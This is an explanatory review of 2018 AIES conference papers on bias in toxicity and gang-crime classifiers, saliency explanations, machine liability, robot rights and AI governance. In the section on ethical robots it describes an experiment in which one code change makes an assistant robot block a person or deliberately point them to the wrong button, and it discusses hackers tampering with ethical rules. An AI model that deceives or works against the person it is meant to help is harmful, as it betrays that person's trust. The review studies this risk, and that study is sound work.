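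The team added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected identity words. They assumed that these passages were non-toxic, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5 per cent were. For each word, they added enough passages to bring the proportion of toxic examples down to the average for the whole dataset. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and the model was sensitive to length. They also trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages to test whether extra data of any kind would help.

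To test the models, they made 77,000 examples by putting identity words into template sentences, half of them toxic. One measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With the added passages, AUROC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on the templates and barely changed on ordinary comments, from 0.960 to 0.959. The differences between identity words shrank by 29 per cent in total for false positive rates and by 16 per cent for false negative rates. The control model did not improve on either, so the diagnosis was right, but most of the measured bias remained.

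Dixon and colleagues distinguished bias in a model from unfairness in its use. A model might give comments containing the word "gay" toxicity scores that are too high. If a website deletes every comment above a certain score, it will delete harmless comments by people who write about being gay. If moderators instead read the highest-scoring comments first and publish the harmless ones, those people's comments will appear sooner than other people's.

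The team chose 51 identity words by hand and tested on artificial sentences, and later work addressed both the measurements and the remedy. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, warned that the choice of cut-off score can drastically change a measure of bias, and offered measures that need no cut-off. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) objected to the cost of collecting and labelling extra data, and got comparable results by reweighting the existing comments. The Jigsaw team had used article text to avoid labelling, so that part of the objection is a little unfair, but reweighting does remove the need to collect extra text.

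The false alarms also persisted. At the next AIES, *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) reported that toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic but "Some people are straight" as harmless. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2020) described the same tendency in Perspective API, Jigsaw's widely used comment filter.

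### Explaining a game-playing network

Counting errors can show that a system treats groups differently, but not why. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, one of two joint winners of the best paper award, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) tried to explain individual decisions made by networks that learn by trial and error to play Atari games such as Ms. Pac-Man. Such a network estimates how many points will follow each possible move and makes the move with the highest estimate.

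Earlier methods highlighted the pixels with the most influence on that estimate, which produced blurry patches. Iyer and colleagues used whole objects. Their program finds each ghost, pellet or cherry by comparing the screen with stored pictures, paints over one object at a time with the background colour, and runs the network again. The influence of an object is

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s₀, a)

where Q is the estimated value of move a, s is the real screen and s₀ is the screen without the object. If moving right is worth 50 with a cherry on the screen and 35 without it, the cherry scores +15. If painting over a ghost raises the value from 50 to 60, the ghost scores −10. The program then shades each object by its score to make an "object saliency map".

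Forty people at the University of Pittsburgh tested the maps. In one task they watched a five-second clip of the game and judged whether a set of maps came from it. They were right 61 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, and improved from 56.5 per cent in the first half of the trials to 65.5 per cent in the second. In a harder task they predicted the next move. Those who saw maps were right 58.0 per cent of the time and those who saw ordinary screenshots 56.5 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

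The averages hid some variation between scenes. In one scene, 75 per cent of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to turn left for a cherry, while 60 per cent of the map group correctly expected it to carry on down towards some pellets. The maps were better in two of the ten scenes and the screenshots in one. A few such differences can arise by chance in ten comparisons, but a test across all the scenes also indicated that the maps' value depended on the situation.

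The paper that won the 2018 AIES Best Paper Award describes its method as enabling explanations "that are intelligible to humans". The experiment modestly supports this claim, because people could connect the maps to the game but did not predict it better overall. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers used saliency maps and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They recommended using the maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by changing the game. A map might show that a cherry raised the value of a move, but the viewer has to infer why.

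### Classifying crimes as gang-related

The session on transparency and social good, which included Iyer's paper, also included the most disputed one, *Partially Generative Neural Networks for Gang Crime Classification with Partial Information*. Seo, Chan and colleagues wanted software to decide whether a violent crime in Los Angeles was gang-related, which specially trained police officers did by hand. The researchers argued that this took time away from preventing further violence and that officers often had incomplete records. Investigators had tied more than half of the homicides in Los Angeles and Chicago to gangs, so a quick answer from the first available facts could be valuable.

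The team used police records of homicides, robberies and aggravated assaults from 2014 to 2016. Their model had five inputs: the number of suspects, the main weapon, the type of premises, the gang territory according to a 2009 map, and the officer's written narrative. The team treated labels assigned by officers in the gang division as the correct answers. The police count a crime as gang-related if there is any evidence that a suspect or victim belongs to a gang, or that the crime is consistent with gang activity. That evidence can include a location in or near gang territory. The map may therefore help the model partly because officers use location when they label crimes, whatever the motive.

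The narrative takes the longest to collect, so the authors tested the network without it. They represented each narrative as 300 numbers, averaged over its words. During training, part of the network learned to produce similar numbers from the other four inputs, and these replaced the narrative when it was missing. The Verge's *A pioneer in predictive policing is starting a troubling new project* called the result "effectively, an algorithmically written crime report", but the network produces numbers, not text. It generates them from the other four inputs alone, without access to what a witness said.

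On the 2015 data, the model reached an AUROC of 0.9239 with the narrative and 0.8595 without it. The best comparison model, which used a more conventional network to fill in for the missing narrative, reached 0.8028. Without the narrative, the model's shortfall from a perfect score of 1 was about 29 per cent smaller than the comparison model's. The reduction was 26 per cent on the 2016 data but only 11 per cent on the 2014 data. The simpler comparison models were at a disadvantage because they were trained with narratives and then tested with zeros in their place. A model trained on the four facts alone would have been a fairer test of what the generated numbers added, but the paper does not report one.

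A good AUROC also says little about how many of the flagged crimes are really gang-related, because it does not depend on how common such crimes are. Half of the crimes in the test set were gang-related. In the full records, the figure was about 12 to 18 per cent for robberies and assaults, though around 60 per cent for homicides. Suppose the model catches 80 per cent of gang-related crimes and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others. Those rates are assumed for illustration, and for every 1,000 crimes they give:

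| Gang-related crimes per 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (as in the test set) | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 180 | 144 | 164 | 47% |
| 120 | 96 | 176 | 35% |

For robberies and assaults, most flags would be wrong. A stricter cut-off would make a larger share of them correct but would miss more gang-related crimes. Whether the errors are tolerable depends on how the flags are used, as with Jigsaw's comment filter. A wrong flag does little harm if it sends a case to an experienced officer sooner, but it could put someone in prison for years if it affects charges.

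### Objections to the classifier

The Verge reported that the paper raised significant ethical concerns. It also reported that being linked to a gang crime in California can bring extra charges, longer sentences and court orders restricting where a person goes and whom they meet. Co-author Hau Chan responded to ethical concerns by saying that, as a researcher, he did not know the appropriate answer. The Verge initially quoted him as saying "I'm just an engineer", but withdrew the quotation because he never said it.

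Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made the most important technical objection. The model predicts whether Los Angeles officers would call a crime gang-related, so it will reproduce any bias the officers have. He also criticised the authors for not checking whether the model's decisions or errors differed by race, although methods for doing so were well known.

Such a check would have been worthwhile, but it could not have answered his first objection, because it counts errors against the officers' labels, which may be wrong. Suppose 10 of every 100 robberies in each of two neighbourhoods are gang-related, but officers label 10 as gang-related in one neighbourhood and 20 in the other. A model that copies the labels exactly has a measured error rate of zero in both and satisfies equality of odds, yet it wrongly marks ten robberies in the second as gang-related.

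There is some evidence that California's gang records were unreliable. The California State Auditor (2016) examined CalGang, a database of suspected gang members shared by police across the state, and found that its oversight did not ensure respect for privacy rights. The ACLU of Southern California pointed out that 42 people in it were supposedly less than a year old when police entered them, 28 of them for "admitting" to being gang members. According to Ho's *Auditor calls for DOJ oversight of Calif. gang database*, CalGang tracked about 150,000 people, 85 per cent of them Latino or African American. This evidence is indirect because the database labels people and the classifier labels crimes, but both depend partly on police judgements about who belongs to a gang.

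Micha Gorelick, an engineer at a machine learning company, objected most strongly to the map. He told The Verge that marking whole neighbourhoods as gang territory in a city like Los Angeles amounts to "encoding racial bias". The map was also at least five years older than the crimes. Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist and co-author, replied that it was the latest he could get and that territories move less than people think. Aaron Harvey, a San Diego activist who had successfully fought a gang conspiracy charge, disputed Brantingham's claim about territories and feared that the software would turn old police allegations into new ones.

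Brantingham said the work was basic research, long before any use in the field. His co-author Milind Tambe described their centre's purpose as "AI for Social Good". Wilson answered that researchers had defended other controversial classifiers as preliminary, and that this defence left open whether anyone should do the research at all. The question was more pressing because Brantingham had done earlier research funded by the military and then co-founded PredPol, which sold crime predictions to police. A military programme also helped to fund the gang study.

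He had considered bias in other work. The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020) describes a field experiment in Los Angeles in which he and two colleagues compared patrols sent to PredPol's hotspots with patrols sent to hotspots chosen by police analysts. PredPol's founders said the experiment indicated no increase in minority arrest rates. That result concerns where officers patrol and shows only that the software did no worse than the analysts, who may have been biased too. Still, the gang study had no comparable test.

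Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union had spoken on civil rights and civil liberties the afternoon before the gang-crime talk. In her abstract she asked what people should do with AI, but also "who gets to decide and how". Harvey similarly complained that researchers could reach conclusions about a neighbourhood without dealing with the people who lived there. Neither better accuracy nor equal error rates would resolve that complaint, since the residents would still have no say in whether police used the software.

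The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (then FAT*, now FAccT) first met in New York on 23 and 24 February 2018, three weeks after AIES. FAccT's published programme lists Wilson as one of the two programme committee chairs. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gave a keynote on what discrimination is and when it is wrong.

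## Autonomy, responsibility and governance

Most of the papers in the law and philosophy sessions were about autonomy, meaning either a machine's ability to act without case-by-case human direction or a person's control over their own decisions. Machine autonomy can reduce human autonomy, as when a hospital lets a program choose treatments instead of doctors. When a machine causes harm through an action nobody directed, it is also less clear who should answer for it.

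### Machines that can break the rules

Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, tied blame to how a machine comes to behave well. An implicit ethical agent meets people's expectations because it cannot violate them, while an explicit one weighs its options against those expectations and could still choose wrongly. The philosopher James Moor introduced the terms and distinguished the two by how a machine reasons internally. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues wanted a test that outside observers could use, since many systems are too opaque for a regulator to inspect.

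One example is a robotic floor cleaner that might push a toddler down the stairs. If the manufacturer can prove that it never will, the cleaner is implicitly ethical, and a push would be a malfunction, like an electric shock from a toaster. Nobody can prove this for an ordinary home, where people and objects move about. At best, someone can find a theory that counts pushing toddlers as wrong and predicts the cleaner's choices better than any rival theory. If such a theory exists but nobody can guarantee that the cleaner will always act in line with it, the cleaner is explicitly ethical.

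The team also defined the two terms formally, using sets of actions. For an implicit agent, every forbidden action is also a defect. For an explicit agent, at least one forbidden action is not a defect, so the machine can do wrong while working as the manufacturer promised. A machine therefore cannot be both an implicit and an explicit agent in the same situation.

A machine that can break rules is sometimes better than one that cannot, because a driverless car might have to break a traffic rule to avoid a serious accident, and most important rules are too vague to apply without judgement. However, product liability law deals with defects, so Dyrkolbotn and colleagues thought it would work only for implicit agents. For explicit agents, they wanted something closer to the law of negligence, applied to the machine's own conduct. They opposed relying only on strict liability, under which someone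 pays regardless of fault, because it would discourage companies from building explicit agents and shield the technology from close examination after an accident.

Under their proposal, people's inability to predict or control a machine counts as evidence of its autonomy, so a company that tests its product less could find it easier to blame the machine. They limit this risk by requiring a theory that has already predicted some of the machine's behaviour, and by blaming the machine's decision only where the developers did their best. A court would still have to decide whether the developers had done so, which is much the same question as in an ordinary negligence case against the company.

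### Turning a helpful robot into a harmful one

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) disputed the view that engineers should build robots that take ethics into account if they can. They based their argument on an experiment with two humanoid robots, each 60 centimetres tall. One stood in for a person, who had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which brought a reward and which a penalty. The other robot, the assistant, had this information. About once a second, it predicted what would happen if it did nothing, walked to either button or pointed at either button, and scored each outcome.

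Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in an earlier version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, gave the formula for the score:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres from the wrong button to where the person or the assistant ends up. Standing on the wrong button scores 0.08, and standing at least 0.75 metres away scores more than 0.99. The ethical assistant maximised the person's score. By changing a single line of code, the researchers made it maximise its own score instead, or the negative of the person's score.

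| Assistant | What it maximises | When the person heads for the right button | When the person heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The person's score | Does nothing | Points to the right button, and the person switches |
| Competitive | Its own score | Goes to the right button and blocks the person | Goes to the right button and ignores the person |
| Aggressive | Minus the person's score | Points to the wrong button, and the person switches | Does nothing |

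The experiment shows that a robot can use the same predictions to help or harm someone, which the authors called "hardly surprising". The minus sign is the kind of fault that Carey studied in his shutdown games, except that here someone might introduce it on purpose. The deception was easier than it would be with a real person, because the stand-in robot always went wherever the assistant pointed. A real person might stop trusting the assistant after losing a few times.

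Vanderelst and Winfield had "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into driverless cars and other safety-critical robots, because someone might tamper with it. They considered dishonest manufacturers, settings that a user could change, and hackers, who worried them most. Hackers can attack any car, but they argued that a car with explicit ethics is much easier to turn into a weapon, because its behaviour depends on a small number of rules.

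The experiment did not test that argument, because nobody tried to hack the robots or compared them with a robot that had no ethical rules. The argument is also doubtful for driverless cars. Any car that avoids pedestrians has to predict where they will walk and treat a collision as a bad outcome, so an attacker could reverse that preference too.

The 2016 version reported the same three experiments, but its authors were still "advocating for ethical robots". In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield (2018) wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but he was no longer sure. He had changed his mind about the risks without new experimental data. He still thought engineers must design every robot to be implicitly ethical.

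His assistant was probably already an implicit agent by Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' definition. They held that a machine that only calculates which option scores highest is not reasoning about ethics, even if it works out the scores itself. On that view, a reversed sign would be a product defect that existing law could deal with.

Vanderelst and Winfield also concluded that engineers could not guarantee the security of ethical robots without regulation and legislation. According to Abel, when someone in the audience asked about governance, Vanderelst said it was very important but he was not an expert in it.

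### What people might owe to machines

Two speakers considered whether people have obligations towards robots. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (Estrada, 2018) started from a 1947 lecture in which Alan Turing asked for "fair play" for machines. Turing objected that people forgive a mathematician's blunders but not a machine's, and added that a machine needs contact with people to adapt to their standards. Estrada applied this to service robots in public places, such as the delivery robots that San Francisco restricted in 2017. He argued that giving them rights would be fair because it would align the interests of people and machines. This is a reason to let robots learn among people, but it does not show that keeping a robot off the pavement wrongs the robot.

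Scheessele (2018), in *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines*, asked whether a robot can be wronged. He ranked moral status by three thresholds: having a good of one's own, being able to feel pleasure and pain, and being a moral agent. He thought that some current machines meet only the lowest, as plants do. His example was a robot that refused an order to walk off a table. Its designers had given it the function of staying intact, so damage is bad for it in roughly the way that drought is bad for an oak. In his view, people would have meaningful obligations only to machines that also function as if they were moral agents, and those obligations would be weaker than obligations to animals that feel pain. For example, he would give the last place in a lifeboat to the family pet before the robot.

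### When people want a computer to decide

In *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018) asked the public which decisions computers should make. They recruited 627 participants, in six samples of 88 to 154, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The Future of Life Institute funded the work.

Participants in the first three samples rated whether computers or humans should decide in 18 scenarios, including criminal sentencing, a car's following distance and the choice of advertisements. The seven-point scale ran from "definitely computers" to "definitely humans". Age made no difference, and no personality measure predicted the answers consistently. Telling people that a human could override the computer also made no difference, which surprised the researchers. People were more willing to let computers decide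 if they thought computers were good at complicated tasks, or if they had already heard about or experienced computers making that kind of decision. The link with earlier exposure was statistically significant in 16 of the 18 scenarios in one sample but only 7 in the next.

This link does not prove that exposure causes acceptance, since people who like computers may read more about them. The team therefore asked another 177 people to rate six scenarios, read an article about kidney exchanges, and rate the scenarios again. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Every version of the article mentioned that either computers or humans could direct an exchange. Some added that computers already did so, some that computers were believed to achieve higher success rates, and some both.

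After reading, people moved towards computers by an average of 0.49 points on a five-point scale. Strangely, the article with neither statement seemed to have more effect than an article with only one. The researchers suspected that people who read one piece of evidence noticed that the other was missing, and tested this with 154 more participants. Those who imagined hearing that computers already ran kidney exchanges moved 0.78 points towards computers. With the added statement that there was not yet enough data to compare success rates, people moved 0.29 points towards humans instead.

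The most likely explanation is that people take a computer's use as a sign that it works. *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, a later AIES study, supports this. It found that people generally favoured human decision-makers, but that this preference came from those who expected humans to perform better in practice.

The evidence that exposure itself changes opinions is weaker. No comparison group read an unrelated article, and participants gave both sets of ratings in one session, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Opinions on who should investigate bribery also moved slightly towards computers, although the article was about kidneys and the researchers had predicted no change. The organisers' retrospective in AI Matters overstated the result by saying that people wanted AI to decide mainly when they had previous exposure to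 it.

If exposure does increase acceptance, surveys are a poor guide to whether a system should be used. A hospital that installs a program first and asks patients later will get a more favourable answer than one that asks beforehand, even if the program is no better.

### Approving driverless cars in stages

Even if the public accepts a machine, regulators still need a way to decide whether it is safe enough. London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed a regulatory system for driverless cars modelled on how the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. They had made the case the year before, as Carnegie Mellon University reported in *AI Ethics Experts Propose Driverless Car Regulations Similar To Drug Approval Process*.

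Regulators currently set performance standards for vehicles in well-defined conditions and license drivers separately. A driving test is short because examiners assume that someone who knows the rules and can complete a simple course will also cope with unfamiliar roads. That assumption is reasonable for people, but a car's software may handle every street in the test and fail on a new one. London and Danks pointed out that no regulator could assess how well a vehicle would do a human driver's job in unfamiliar conditions.

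In medicine, too, researchers often cannot predict from theory how a drug will affect a new group of patients, so regulators approve drugs in stages and keep monitoring them afterwards. In Abel's notes, the stages for cars are early, transitional and confirmatory testing, and a regulator could send a car back to an earlier stage if problems appeared. A company might begin on a closed track, move to a few quiet streets with a safety driver, and then add busier roads and worse weather as evidence accumulated.

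The speakers expected this system to increase trust and adoption, but acknowledged that it would be more invasive and would require dangerous tests in public. The comparison with medicine is weakest on public testing, because patients in a drug trial agree to take part and pedestrians near a test car do not. An approved drug also keeps the same formula, while a software update can change how a car drives, so a regulator would have to decide which updates need new tests. Even so, the proposal suits the machines that Dyrkolbotn and colleagues called explicit agents, because nobody can guarantee how they will behave and a regulator has to rely on accumulated evidence.

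### Accidents and standards

Matthijs Maas doubted that any approval process could prevent every accident. He drew on "normal accidents", a concept the sociologist Charles Perrow developed to explain disasters in complex industrial systems. Small faults in such a system can combine in unforeseen ways, and if the parts are tightly linked, the failure can spread before anyone can step in. Maas argued that AI systems are complex, opaque, fast and tightly linked, and that competition pushes their makers to put other goals ahead of safety.

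He concluded that regulators should not rely only on automatic fail-safes or a human supervisor, because a fail-safe adds another part that can interact badly with the rest and a supervisor may be too slow. He wanted regulators to reduce the things that make accidents likely, such as complexity and opacity. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) starts from a similar premise about robots that keep learning. It argues that full alignment is impossible, so designers should work out under what conditions society could accept the remaining incidents.

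Technical standards are one way to apply such ideas without new laws, and the panel that closed the Friday programme discussed them. John Havens of the engineering association IEEE organised the panel and was listed as moderator in the programme guide, but he could not attend. Simson Garfinkel, who represented ACM's US policy council, chaired it in his place. The other panelists came from IEEE, the British Standards Institution and the Japanese company NEC.

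Engineering standards had traditionally dealt with safety and with whether products work together. The panel's abstract described two attempts to add ethics: IEEE's thirteen P7000 projects and the British standard BS 8611. According to Winfield, BS 8611 lists 20 ethical risks of robots and ways to reduce them. He and Vanderelst hoped such standards would discourage manufacturers from misusing ethical robots.

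### An international body or a coordinating committee

Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith wanted governments to create an International AI Organisation. They proposed that it start informally, without a binding treaty, by helping countries coordinate their policies, avoid conflicting rules and ease tensions that could lead to an arms race. The best argument for their plan is that AI crosses borders, which limits what any one country's laws can do. If one country bans a risky system, a company can develop it in another, and each government may hold back from regulating for fear of putting its own industry at a disadvantage.

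Wendell Wallach and Gary Marchant, who both chaired the session and spoke in it, preferred a committee outside any government. It would coordinate the many bodies that already write standards and codes of conduct for AI. They proposed one pilot project on AI and robotics and another on synthetic biology. Their best argument was that a technology may change before a legislature can pass a law about it, whereas a committee can revise a code of conduct much sooner. They had not settled who would pay for the committee or how it should be organised.

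In the discussion that Abel recorded, Marchant admitted that codes of conduct are hard to enforce but suggested that liability insurers could put pressure on companies. Erdélyi replied that enforceability was an illusion because countries form coalitions against rules they dislike, so any system depends on consensus. Maas warned that if a single global body made a serious mistake early, it would lose legitimacy and make later attempts harder.

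The two plans were similar in that both relied more on persuasion than on binding law. They differed mainly in who would take part. A committee of companies, researchers and standards bodies could probably agree on how to test for bias sooner than governments could, but it would have much less influence over an arms race, because governments control armies and military budgets.

### The risks of race talk

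Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh were concerned that governments and companies had begun to describe AI development as a race. Their paper, "An AI Race: Rhetoric and Risks", shared the best paper award. As Abel recorded the talk, they separated the risks into three groups:

- Talk of a race is harmful even if there is no race. It discourages the broad public debate that AI needs, because debate takes time, and it can start a real race.
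- A real race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and makes conflict between countries more likely.
- Winning a race is also dangerous, because it concentrates power in the hands of the winner, who may abuse it or provoke others to fight.

The first group contains their most original claim, that words alone can start a race. A game with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Two countries each choose whether to develop AI carefully or to hurry. If both are careful, each gets 4. If only one hurries, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both hurry, each gets 2. Let p be one country's estimate of the probability that its rival will hurry. Being careful is worth 4(1 − p) on average, and hurrying is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p, so being careful is better only if p is below one third. If speeches about a race raise each country's estimate from 20 to 50 per cent, both will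 hurry, although both would have preferred to be careful together.

An obvious objection is that the competition is real, whatever people call it. In the game, a country that hurries alone might then get 5 instead of 3, which is more than it would get by being careful. Hurrying would be worth 5(1 − p) + 2p, which is more than the 4(1 − p) from being careful for every value of p. Each country would hurry even if it were certain that its rival wouldn't, so a change of language would make no difference.

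Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that leadership in AI was becoming a priority for countries and companies, and two of their three groups of risks depend on there being a real race. They recommended talking about AI as a global good, cooperating on safety-critical systems and developing AI in ways that earn public trust. They also wanted to share AI's power and benefits widely, so that it would matter less who developed it first.

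That last proposal is their best answer to the objection, because it would change the rewards as well as the language. If sharing lowered the reward for hurrying alone from 5 back to 3, each country would again have a reason to be careful as long as it trusted the other. But the country most likely to win has the least reason to agree to share.

They also argued that researchers should promote positive accounts of AI and lobby policymakers to adopt them. They recognised that even discussing how powerful AI might become could encourage the competition they feared. Researchers who followed this advice would have to avoid playing down a real race, because policymakers need to know about one in order to slow it.
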